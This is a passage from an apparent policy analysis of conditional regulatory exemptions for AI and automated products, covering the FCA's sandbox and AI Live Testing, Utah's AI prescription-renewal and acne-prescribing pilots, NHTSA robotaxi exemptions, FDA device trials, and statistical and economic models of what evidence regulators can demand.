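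Applicants needed a developed prototype that was almost ready for the market, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). Many sandbox firms had been at an earlier stage, but even a prototype this developed doesn't prove that a system works well with customers. Accepted firms work with FCA staff and Advai, a London company that specializes in testing AI, to decide how to evaluate the system, monitor it in use, and manage its risks. The FCA has presented these as questions for each firm to work through rather than as a test with a common pass mark.

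The program looks much more like supervised practice than an exemption. The FCA offers participants advice and technical help, which don't exempt them from any rules. Banks such as NatWest and Santander, like Waymo, needed no exemption. They were already authorized and could generally use AI without special permission if they complied with existing rules, but they volunteered for closer supervision.

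It is too early to say what the tests have achieved. Scottish Financial News' *FCA expands AI Live Testing to eight more firms* (2026) reported that the second group was due to finish by the end of 2026. The FCA also planned a report that year on good and poor practice with AI in finance. It does not expect to publish its evaluation of the program until the first quarter of 2027, according to its *FS25/5* (2025).

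### Favored firms

In 2018 Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, worried that regulators who host sandboxes could become gatekeepers and slow innovation. The same year, a Financial Times article argued that sandboxes could harm consumers and put start-ups left outside at a disadvantage. Cornelli and colleagues mention both objections, and their results give some support to the concern about excluded start-ups, because firms that the FCA turns away have a harder time competing if the sandbox makes it easier to raise money.

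Firms value the credibility that admission to the sandbox gives them. In a Deloitte survey that FF News covered, some participants called admission a "badge of honour" and thought it improved their standing with customers and investors. Cornely wrote that being in the sandbox gave Count's users confidence that its systems were "robust and fully compliant", although Count was still being tested and was not yet fully authorized.

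Admission to the sandbox is a problem when it gives a firm credibility before its test has produced the evidence to support it. Cornelli and colleagues found that funding rose within the first quarter after entry, when a six-month test would be at most half finished. Investors were responding to the FCA's decision to admit a firm, which the FCA based mainly on a promising idea and a sound plan. Professional investors can make their own inquiries, but someone choosing a pension app is much more likely to assume that the FCA has checked the advice.

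The FCA has a good answer to the charge of favoritism. It publishes its criteria and lets any firm apply, and its help is worth most to small firms that can't afford large banks' compliance departments. Rivals may also benefit. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of positive spillovers to firms outside the sandbox.

The FCA's answer on credibility is weaker. It tells firms on its *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* page not to apply for the sake of an endorsement, but it advertises in its ten-year review that sandbox firms are 50 percent more likely to raise funding than their peers. The FCA can't reasonably expect firms to ignore an advantage it promotes.

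Firms already have to give the FCA a final report on each test, but the FCA's 2017 review described most tests without naming the firm or giving figures. Firms would reasonably want to keep some commercial details private, but a short public summary of what each firm tested, how many customers were involved, and what went wrong would give investors and customers a better basis for judging the firm than its admission to the sandbox alone. It would also let firms outside the sandbox learn from the tests.

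## Utah's agreements for AI that prescribes medicines

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an office that can set aside state law for one company, for a limited time, so that it can test an AI product on real customers. Britain's FCA has no such power over national law for the firms in its sandbox. Several of the Utah office's agreements cover prescribing. The first went to Doctronic, a New York start-up whose software renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Nolla Health later became the first company allowed to issue new prescriptions, for acne. Both companies relied mainly on figures showing how often their software agreed with clinicians, and both had to let physicians check the first prescriptions before patients received them.

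### Setting a rule aside for one company

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the industry also signs the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, though the office can extend it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version despite its title, with signatures from October 2025. In it, the Division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorizes a renewal, if the company follows the terms. Much of the relief is therefore enforcement discretion, but it works as a conditional exemption.

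Every prescription still carries a licensed physician's name. The office cites this as evidence that a practitioner is accountable for each order, and says the licensing standards for those practitioners are "untouched". But under Doctronic's agreement, the Division will not discipline a physician who had no direct contact with the patient and served only as the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, so accountability in these cases depends mostly on malpractice law.

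The office says companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enroll a patient. The terms Doctronic signed do not include this requirement, although they protect the state from claims arising from the company's work.

The agreement is not an endorsement, and Doctronic needs the office's approval to mention it in advertising. The Utah Department of Commerce promoted the agreement more freely in its own announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

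### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient verifies their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a prescription database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

The software asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue lab tests. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician.

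The agreement excludes controlled substances. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) put the number of eligible drugs at 190 and reported that painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs were excluded, but the agreement's list includes the painkillers ibuprofen and naproxen. It also includes drugs that can do serious harm if a patient's condition has changed, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

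### Evidence from a different task

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites one study of its software. The study compared the software with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and the treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2 percent, or all but four. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study.

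Both figures can be right, because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. But the second depends on how loosely the researchers defined "aligned", and the proposal does not include their definition. The researchers measured how often the software agreed with a clinician, not whether patients got better. Experts who reviewed the cases with conflicting diagnoses judged the software's performance superior in 36.1 percent of them, but the proposal does not report how often they preferred the clinician.

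A larger problem is that urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions. Urgent-care clinicians diagnose new complaints, while renewing a prescription means deciding whether a drug is still safe for someone who has taken it for months or years. Software could diagnose new complaints well but fail to detect that a patient's kidneys have worsened. The proposal contains no test of renewal decisions, so the first direct evidence would have to come from the pilot.

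In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks applicants for "any evidence the product will work as intended" and gives published research, testing before launch and FDA clearance as examples. IDx, by contrast, had to meet accuracy targets for the exact decision its software would make.

The office now describes a more thorough review. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company submits a proposal, typically 20 to more than 50 pages long, whereas Doctronic's published proposal is 10 pages. Outside experts assess the proposal, and the company gives officials its own test cases and a version of the product that they can try to break. The office may still accept a firm commitment to add a safeguard later.

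### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla announced its authorization on October 5, 2026, and its pilot runs until October 5, 2027. Adults in Utah send the app photographs of their face and answer health questions. The software assesses their acne and chooses among preapproved topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

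Choosing a first treatment requires a diagnosis, so it is harder than renewing a prescription, but the state limited the software to low-risk drugs. "Hard stops" prevent it from treating anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the drugs. It cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, the powerful acne drug once sold as Accutane.

Nolla's main published evidence is that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without the number of cases, because if clinicians had reviewed 50, it could reflect a single disagreement. It also matters whether the clinicians saw the software's answer before giving their own, since people tend to go along with a reasonable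 suggestion. Practicing physicians and dermatologists outside the company reviewed the program's design before approval.

### From full review to samples

Both pilots start with physicians approving every prescription and relax the checks in stages. Bruce and ASCO AI in Oncology describe Nolla's stages by number of patients, but the office's FAQ lists stricter conditions for advancing and presents them as the model for this kind of pilot.

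| Stage | Doctronic's agreement | Nolla, as reported at launch | The office's FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients | Every prescription, by two independent physicians |
| Review afterward | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Daily, up to the 500th patient | Weekly, after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" |
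| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample | At least 10% each month |

"Independent" may mean only that the two physicians work separately from each other. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot.

Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure, among other things, how often physicians agree with the software and how often pharmacists refer a case, but it sets no minimum for any of these measures. The company reports monthly on renewals approved and denied, agreement rates for each, complaints, and any harm it learns about. Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaks the terms and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement is void and the Division can enforce the law as usual.

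The office says that companies running pilots like Nolla's must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe injury within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. This rule is firmer than the power to cancel a pilot, and more useful because officials can respond to a problem without closing the whole service.

The state also tightened Doctronic's first stage. Previously, 250 patients were spread over about 190 drugs, so physicians might see a given drug once or twice, or never. The company must now complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines and get the office's approval before that group can advance. A good record with cholesterol pills therefore no longer counts toward letting the software renew blood thinners unsupervised.

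Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company would check only 10 percent of cases in the next stage. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every case in that stage, and the office's list of changes to the agreement does not include a reduction.

### What 100 error-free cases can rule out

If physicians approved Nolla's first 100 prescriptions without finding a mistake, that would be good evidence against a true error rate of 5 percent, but little evidence against a rate of 1 percent. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 cases, that chance is less than 1 percent when the error rate is 5 percent, and 37 percent when it is 1 percent.

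The limits below follow the usual convention of ruling out any error rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time.

| Cases with no errors | Highest error rate not ruled out | Chance of never seeing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

These are best cases because they assume that the physicians catch every error, later patients resemble the early ones, and the company does not change the software in the meantime.

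The limits are much weaker for hard stops, because only patients who should be blocked test them. If 10 of the first 100 patients were pregnant or otherwise ineligible, and the software caught all 10, it could still miss about one in four such patients. Simple rules are less likely to fail at random than an AI's judgment, but they depend on patients answering truthfully. Testers could learn more by submitting hundreds of invented ineligible patients before launch than by waiting for real ones.

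For acne creams, 100 cases may still be a reasonable place to start. Most mistakes would irritate the skin or fail to treat the acne, and the patient can stop using the cream. An error rate of 1 percent would be much harder to accept for blood thinners, because a wrong renewal could cause serious bleeding.

### The medical board's objection

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected to Doctronic's pilot as soon as the state announced it. He told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. State officials answered that the program could cut costs, prevent gaps in medication and relieve overstretched rural doctors.

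Utah's own Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected, complaining in a letter on April 20, 2026, that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of its 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's response the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and write suitable policies.

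The state kept the pilot running but changed how it handles new pilots. The board set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals. Nolla worked with the board before its launch.

One objection, published in Drug Topics (2026), was that Doctronic cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Doctronic anticipated this type of criticism in its proposal, pointing out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

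The reply is fair if Doctronic is compared with ordinary practice. But a patient's usual doctor can generally look up past readings and test results, while Doctronic depends heavily on what the patient reports. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered requiring access to those records as a condition of the pilot, and compared the benefits with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The contract changes it has since listed do not include access to records.

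### Results so far

About three months after launch, physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal. In an update on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office said neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases in which its software and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, but it had anecdotes about convenience, service in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

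The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence that the software is safe, since physicians could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The disagreements between the physicians and the software are more informative, but Doctronic supplied the analysis of them.

Outsiders also tried to make the system misbehave and found possible vulnerabilities when a user deliberately tried to manipulate it. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the release of controlled substances. The hard stops address the most obvious reason to attack such a system, but a patient who badly wants a drug might also mislead it about side effects or a missed blood test.

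The state later released data showing that clinicians agreed with most of the software's recommendations, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. High overall agreement is easy to achieve if most requests are routine. If physicians would approve 97 of every 100 requests, software that approved everything would agree with them 97 percent of the time but wrongly approve the other three. The separate rates for approvals and denials in Doctronic's monthly reports are therefore more useful. The office also expects companies to publish a comparison of how often physicians disagree with the software and how often they disagree with each other, which would show whether the software is unusual or the cases are hard.

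Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" and that the system handles patients with several conditions well because it checks for drug interactions at every renewal. Repeat use shows that patients find the service convenient, but they can't easily tell whether a renewal was medically sound.

The state announced Doctronic's pilot in January 2026, but its initial 12 months ended that October. The office says continuing past October requires a new decision. Nolla's pilot is too recent to have produced comparable results.

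The state has approved more pilots. Legion Health and August AI have agreements for refills, and Expect Fitness has one for pelvic floor therapy. TechTarget relayed a warning about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start. It also described a proposal by Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, to license AI systems under common standards as they take on clinicians' work.

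### Federal authority

Utah's agreements can set aside state rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves several federal questions open. Nolla's software might be a medical device that needs FDA review, and federal law might allow only a licensed human to prescribe. The FDA can suspend a federal requirement for a device maker through its TEMPO pilot.

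Utah says its agreements cover only state law and do not interfere with the FDA's authority. Doctronic's contract makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. Putting a physician's name on each prescription may help establish who is prescribing, but it does not settle whether the software is a medical device.

The FDA declined to comment on Doctronic's pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore. The firm notes that the agency has sometimes deferred to the states when state law authorizes the conduct. That position is easier to defend for renewals, which resemble the medical practice that states have traditionally regulated, than for Nolla's software, which examines photographs, identifies a disease and selects a drug. The FDA required a clinical trial of IDx-DR, which also examines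 photographs but only recommends seeing a doctor. Acne is far less dangerous than diabetic eye disease, and that could justify a lighter review, but low risk alone does not take software outside the FDA's authority.

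## The evidence compared across the cases

The FDA asked for the most evidence before approval, and NHTSA asked for the most afterward. In almost every case, the applicant produced the main evidence itself.

| Case | Comparator | Main evidence | Who produced it | Limits on scale | Reporting duties | Power to suspend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro's R2 | The same vehicle with mirrors and a windshield | Arguments from the design | Nuro | 5,000 vehicles over two years | Crashes within 24 hours; a report every 90 days | NHTSA could halt the fleet | Granted in 2020; Nuro later gave up delivery robots |
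| GM's Origin | Never settled | Crash simulations, dummy tests, three million road miles | GM and Cruise | None set | None set | None set | Withdrawn after 32 months |
| Zoox, free rides | None required | Description of the vehicles and service | Zoox | Listed vehicles and roads; at first, 50 vehicles at once | Crashes within one business day; monthly reports | NHTSA could suspend or revoke at its discretion | Zoox moved on to paid rides |
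| Zoox, paid rides | A car that meets every standard | Engineering arguments on eight standards | Zoox | 5,000 vehicles over two years; operational authorizations | Incident reports; monthly reports | The same, plus a fleet-wide stop | Paid service since August 2026 |
| IDx-DR | Fixed accuracy targets | 900-person trial | IDx paid; outsiders held the data and graded the images | None | Injuries and malfunctions | General powers over devices | Authorized in 2018; three similar products followed |
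| DermaSensor | Physicians, and a 90% sensitivity target | Biopsies of 1,579 lesions | The company | None | A follow-up study | General powers over devices | Authorized in 2024; study unfinished |
| Upstart | A conventional lending model | Simulated loan decisions | Upstart | None | Test results; notice of model changes | The CFPB could withdraw its promise | Ended in 2022 at Upstart's request |
| FCA sandbox | Varies by test | A test plan | Each firm | A customer cap in each plan | A final report | An exit plan for each test | Three-quarters of the first group finished |
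| Utah's prescribing pilots | Clinicians' decisions | Rates of agreement with clinicians | Doctronic and Nolla | Physicians approve the first prescriptions | Monthly reports from Doctronic | Either side can end Doctronic's agreement | No serious incident reported in Doctronic's first three months; Nolla's pilot is new |

### Three kinds of showing

Nuro and Zoox argued that their vehicles were at least as safe as ones the law already allowed. An equivalence argument like this can be close to conclusive without much data, as it was for Nuro's missing windshield. But it provides no evidence about features the two products share, such as Nuro's driving software. A product can also pass while having the same faults as the one it is compared with, such as any racial gap in the conventional lending model that Upstart used for comparison.

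Showing that a new product is equivalent to an older one works best when people already know how the older one performs and the new one differs only in ways that engineers can measure. This is true of Zoox's brakes but not of its software's decisions about when to brake.

IDx instead committed to accuracy targets before it saw any results. Of the approaches in these cases, only this one measured beforehand how often a system failed at its actual job and set explicit targets the company could miss. The result means less if the target is weak. For example, DermaSensor could have met one of its targets by doing slightly better than chance. The result also applies only to people like those in the trial, and DermaSensor's trial included few melanomas in darker skin.

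A fixed target also requires an agreed right answer. The FDA could check results against biopsies and expert graders, but there is no agreed right answer for a drive across San Francisco or for pension advice. Upstart's tests had a similar problem, because regulators had not said how large a difference between groups was too large.

The FCA mostly accepted a credible test plan as evidence. A plan can only make it likely that someone will find out how well the product works and that customers will be protected in the meantime. Zoox's demonstration exemption and Doctronic's pilot in Utah were similar. Doctronic's accuracy figures came from a different task, so the plan to have physicians check its prescription renewals mattered more.

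Most of these plans collected evidence but failed to state what result would count against the system. Neither Zoox's first month of reports nor Count Finance's live test had a published pass mark. Utah's later guidance is better because it sets a minimum rate of agreement with physicians.

Congress may require broader evidence from makers of automated trucks and buses. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the draft BUILD America 250 Act would require a safety case explaining how the system recognizes the limits of its operating conditions, detects pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and reaches a safe stop. The safety case would also cover testing, cybersecurity and monitoring in use. Even so, a manufacturer would struggle to prove beforehand that fatal crashes will be rare.

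### How far a clean record goes

The limits on the error rate in Utah's first prescriptions come from the "rule of three". If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without harm is roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without harm, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

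The US traffic death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. GM's three million miles could rule out only a death rate more than about 90 times the national one.

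Zoox's commercial exemption would probably end before its fleet had driven 273 million miles. If Zoox built the legal maximum of 2,500 vehicles at a steady pace in each of the two years, and each vehicle drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 50 million miles in the first year and 150 million in the second. Even with no deaths, those 200 million miles would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third above the national average. The vehicles could stay on the road after the exemption ended and would reach that total in another four or five months.

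The 273-million-mile figure assumes that nobody dies. A fleet as safe as the average driver would have only a 5 percent chance of covering that distance without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22 percent chance. After a single death, the fleet would need about 431 million miles to support the same conclusion. If a fleet's death rate were 20 percent below the human one, confirming the difference would take roughly five billion miles.

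The benchmark is uncertain too. Nevada, where Zoox charges fares, had a rate of 1.32 in 2025, which would lower the requirement to 227 million miles. The national rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), and would raise the requirement to 303 million. All these averages include rural highways and other roads that a city robotaxi seldom uses.

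Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. They estimated that proving reliability could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles, which test fleets would need decades or centuries to drive. Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five cities by June 2026, so the lower end of that range is now within reach. But Waymo drove many of those miles while serving the public, which supports Kalra and Paddock's view that test-driving alone can't prove safety before release.

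IDx needed only 900 people because the errors it was measuring were common. The software's 25 misses were enough to estimate its sensitivity to within about five percentage points. The trial was much less informative about rarer problems. The software missed four of 51 vision-threatening cases, so the true miss rate for such cases could be between about 2 and 19 percent. A harm that never occurred among the 819 people could still affect as many as one in 270.

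### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Crashes that injure someone are hundreds of times more common than deaths, so they reveal a difference in safety much sooner. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes (82 percent) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction is 95 percent, which implies about three instead of 58. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

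The same figures imply how often human drivers have each type of crash, and so how long a clean record would have to be. The last column uses the above assumptions about Zoox's fleet.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | When Zoox's fleet would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.8 | 0.8 million | 7 weeks |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.6 | 1.9 million | 10 weeks |
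| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 6 months |
| Death | 0.011 | 273 million | 4 to 5 months after the exemption ends |

A fleet will have some injury crashes, and a regulator would compare the number with what human drivers would have had over the same distance. At the assumed mileage, the 105 vehicles that Zoox had in July 2026 would cover 4.2 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 16 injury crashes over that distance, so a count of three would be strong evidence that the fleet had a lower injury crash rate. The expected number of deaths with human drivers would be only about 0.05, so a year without a death would be almost no evidence that the fleet had a lower death rate.

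Early answers matter because the software keeps changing. The version that Zoox recalled for failing to detect heavy smoke had been on public roads only since April 23, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). In the 11 weeks before the recall, 105 vehicles would have covered about 0.9 million miles, enough to learn something about injury crashes but nothing about deaths. Evidence from an earlier version is still useful if the changes are small, but nobody can simply add together the miles driven by different versions.

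Counts of more frequent events, such as injury crashes, are an imperfect substitute for counts of deaths. Waymo calculated its own results, which depend on comparing its cars with human drivers who face similar conditions. A car could also avoid most minor collisions but handle a rare, dangerous situation badly. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, and a count of injury crashes leaves out any entry that injured nobody. Regulators therefore also need reports of near misses and rule violations, like those Zoox had to file.

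### What the conditions did

Some conditions limited how many people a system could harm. NHTSA capped the number of vehicles and restricted which roads they could use, the FCA capped the number of customers, and Utah had physicians approve the first prescriptions. The FDA and CFPB set no comparable limits. Caps also slow the collection of evidence, whereas Utah's physicians can stop a bad prescription and record the software's mistake.

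Other conditions, such as DermaSensor's follow-up study, were meant to produce evidence. The most detailed were Zoox's monthly reports, which had to include the location, weather, speed and software version for each event. NHTSA could use the software version to check whether an update had made harsh braking more or less common. Baker Donelson reports that the agency also intended to use data from the commercial exemption to develop a national standard for automated driving.

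A regulator's power to stop a system depended on whether the system legally needed the regulator's permission to run. If NHTSA suspended Zoox's exemption, the vehicles could not legally run, and Zoox could withdraw them quickly because it owned the whole fleet. The CFPB could end only its own promise to Upstart, which went on lending without it. No regulator is known to have used such power to halt a system in the first table against the company's wishes. California restricted Waymo, but under a permit that every driverless operator needs.

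The public saw different parts of the evidence in each case. The FDA published detailed trial results, including unfavorable ones, but required little new data on IDx-DR afterward. NHTSA collected far more data once Zoox's vehicles were running, but in its 2025 letter it told the company to email the monthly reports to the agency and did not require anyone to publish them. Details of the smoke incident became public because ordinary vehicle law requires a recall report. In that report, Zoox said it had found only one such event and no injuries. The CFPB released selected results from Upstart, the FCA described most early tests without naming the firms, and Utah published summaries of Doctronic's early results.

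There is little sign that regulators tightened terms because of the data they had required. Utah came closest when it made Doctronic complete 250 checked prescriptions in each group of medicines. But that change fixed an obvious flaw in the original design, and it is unclear whether the monthly reports prompted it. NHTSA seems to have loosened Zoox's terms. The 2025 letter allowed service in three areas, and by the following July Zoox was also giving rides in Austin and Miami. If Zoox was following its terms, the agency must have approved more areas. The monthly reports may have justified this, but the public cannot tell from the letter.

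### Applications that left no record

These cases are not a fair sample of the companies that sought permission. Nuro, GM, Ford and Zoox filed five petitions for Part 555 exemptions. NHTSA granted two, and the companies withdrew the other three before the agency ruled on them. In its 2025 letter to Zoox, NHTSA counted 295 projects with exempted imported vehicles from 2016 through 2024 but did not say how many requests it turned down.

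The FDA's refusals rarely become public either. Its staff may talk a company out of applying, and companies with weak evidence may never apply, so nobody outside the agencies can calculate how often applicants failed or say with confidence that demanding evidence kept dangerous products off the market. The authorized products may look good because the regulator chose well, or because only strong companies applied.

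The FCA is a partial exception, but its refusal figures are a poor measure of how many unsafe products it kept out, because its most common reasons for refusal did not concern danger to customers.

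## How a conditional exemption works as a bargain

A regulator can end up with good applicants even if it is not a good judge of evidence, as long as companies with weak products find it unprofitable to apply. A conditional exemption can have this effect because the developer gets to deploy its product earlier or more widely than the default rule allows, and in exchange the regulator gets information, limits on the harm the product can do, and the power to stop the deployment.

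How much a developer will concede for an exemption depends on how much the default rule restricts it. A company that can operate freely without an exemption has little reason to make concessions, which is why Upstart could drop its no-action letter when the conditions became inconvenient.

### Strict defaults and disclosure

The idea that a harsh default can draw out information comes from contract law. When a contract omits something, courts usually fill the gap with the term most people would have chosen. In a 1989 article, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that one side dislikes, which they called a penalty default. Their best-known example is an English case from 1854, in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier had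 not known that the mill would stand idle. Under that rule, a miller has a reason to tell the carrier in advance how much a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

A safety rule that fits a new product badly can also work as a penalty default. The maker of a driverless van knows far more about it than NHTSA does, and if a rule requires windshield wipers, the maker can get an exemption only by explaining why the van is safe without them. But nobody wrote the wiper rule to draw out that information, and a penalty default fails if a company can get around it, as Zoox did for years by certifying its own robotaxis. The comparison with contracts is also limited because a robotaxi can injure pedestrians who never agreed to anything, while the miller and the carrier bore most of the consequences of their deal.

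An agency also needs legal authority to offer the exchange. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) uses "big waiver" to mean a power to set aside major requirements that Congress has passed. Its main examples are the No Child Left Behind Act on schools and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance. Barron and Rakoff acknowledge that such powers raise concerns but consider them a good development overall, partly because Congress can take responsibility for a detailed law while leaving an agency room to depart from it. *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, a rejoinder, also supports these powers but rejects Barron and Rakoff's reasoning, which relies on the New Deal scholar James Landis.

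Even a conditional waiver can look like an evasion of the law. In 2012 the Obama administration invited states to seek waivers from some federal welfare rules if they had other programs for getting poor people into work. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Mitt Romney's presidential campaign accused Obama of illegally ending work requirements.

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommend that a regulator start with persuasion and, if the company does not cooperate, move up through warnings and fines to revoking its license. The regulator should rarely need the harshest penalty, but companies must believe the regulator would use it. NHTSA can follow this pattern with Zoox by shrinking the company's service area before considering whether to end the exemption.

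The book also proposes "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules and the regulator approves and enforces them. The FDA's advance approval of software changes comes close to this. To keep the regulator and the company from becoming too friendly, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups the same information, a seat in the negotiations, and the power to sue.

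### A numerical example

Suppose a developer with a safe product would have to spend $20 million to meet a regulator's demand for evidence. A developer with an unsafe product would have to spend $120 million, because it would fail trials, repeat them, and search for conditions in which its product did well. The table shows what each would gain, in millions of dollars, from exemptions of different values.

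| Value of the exemption | Safe developer's gain | Unsafe developer's gain | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −110 | Neither |
| 100 | 80 | −20 | Only the safe developer |
| 150 | 130 | 30 | Both |

When the default rule is weak, the exemption is worth only $10 million because the developer can already do most of what it wants. If it is worth $100 million, the demand for evidence leads only the safe developer to seek the exemption, even if the regulator cannot tell the two developers apart. At $150 million, the unsafe developer seeks it too. The demand for evidence therefore separates the developers only if the exemption's value lies between their costs, here $20 million and $120 million.

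By choosing what evidence to demand, the regulator can influence how hard it is for careful and careless developers to qualify. A burdensome demand does not help if it is equally hard for both. Driving three million miles without a death, which GM cited for the Origin, would be about as hard for a careless developer as for a careful one, because both would probably manage it. Accuracy targets fixed before a trial, like those for IDx-DR, are much harder to meet with inaccurate software.

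Audits can restore the separation when the exemption is very valuable. If the exemption is worth $150 million, the unsafe developer expects to gain $30 million. If audits would expose it one time in four, a fine above $120 million would outweigh that gain. If they would expose it only one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $300 million, which a start-up could not pay, so better detection is more useful than a larger nominal fine.

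Penalties for false statements address a different problem, which is fabrication. The unsafe developer would not spend $120 million to get an exemption worth $100 million, but if it could fabricate its results for $40 million, it would gain $60 million. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $240 million to deter it. The regulator can also make fabrication harder, for example by having outsiders hold the data, as they did in IDx's trial.

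Revocation does not depend on whether the company can pay, and it also stops the harm. Suppose the regulator might revoke the $150 million exemption halfway through, which would cost the developer $75 million. An unsafe developer that sees a 50 percent chance of revocation would value the exemption at $112.5 million, less than the $120 million cost of applying. At a 20 percent chance, it would value the exemption at $135 million and apply. Adding a $100 million fine to each revocation would lower that value to $115 million, and the developer would not apply.

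The example assumes that developers know whether their products are safe. An overconfident developer with an unsafe product would expect to spend only $20 million and would apply in good faith. Neither fines nor the threat of revocation would deter it, so the evidence would have to reveal the problem.

### Project XL

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried this kind of exchange on a large scale in the 1990s. Under Project XL ("excellence and leadership"), the EPA offered companies and public bodies flexibility in its rules if they achieved better environmental results than the rules would have. The White House announced the program in March 1995, and the EPA set a goal of 50 pilot projects. In December 2001, 51 were under way, according to the agency's annual report, *Project XL*. The EPA stopped taking new proposals in January 2003.

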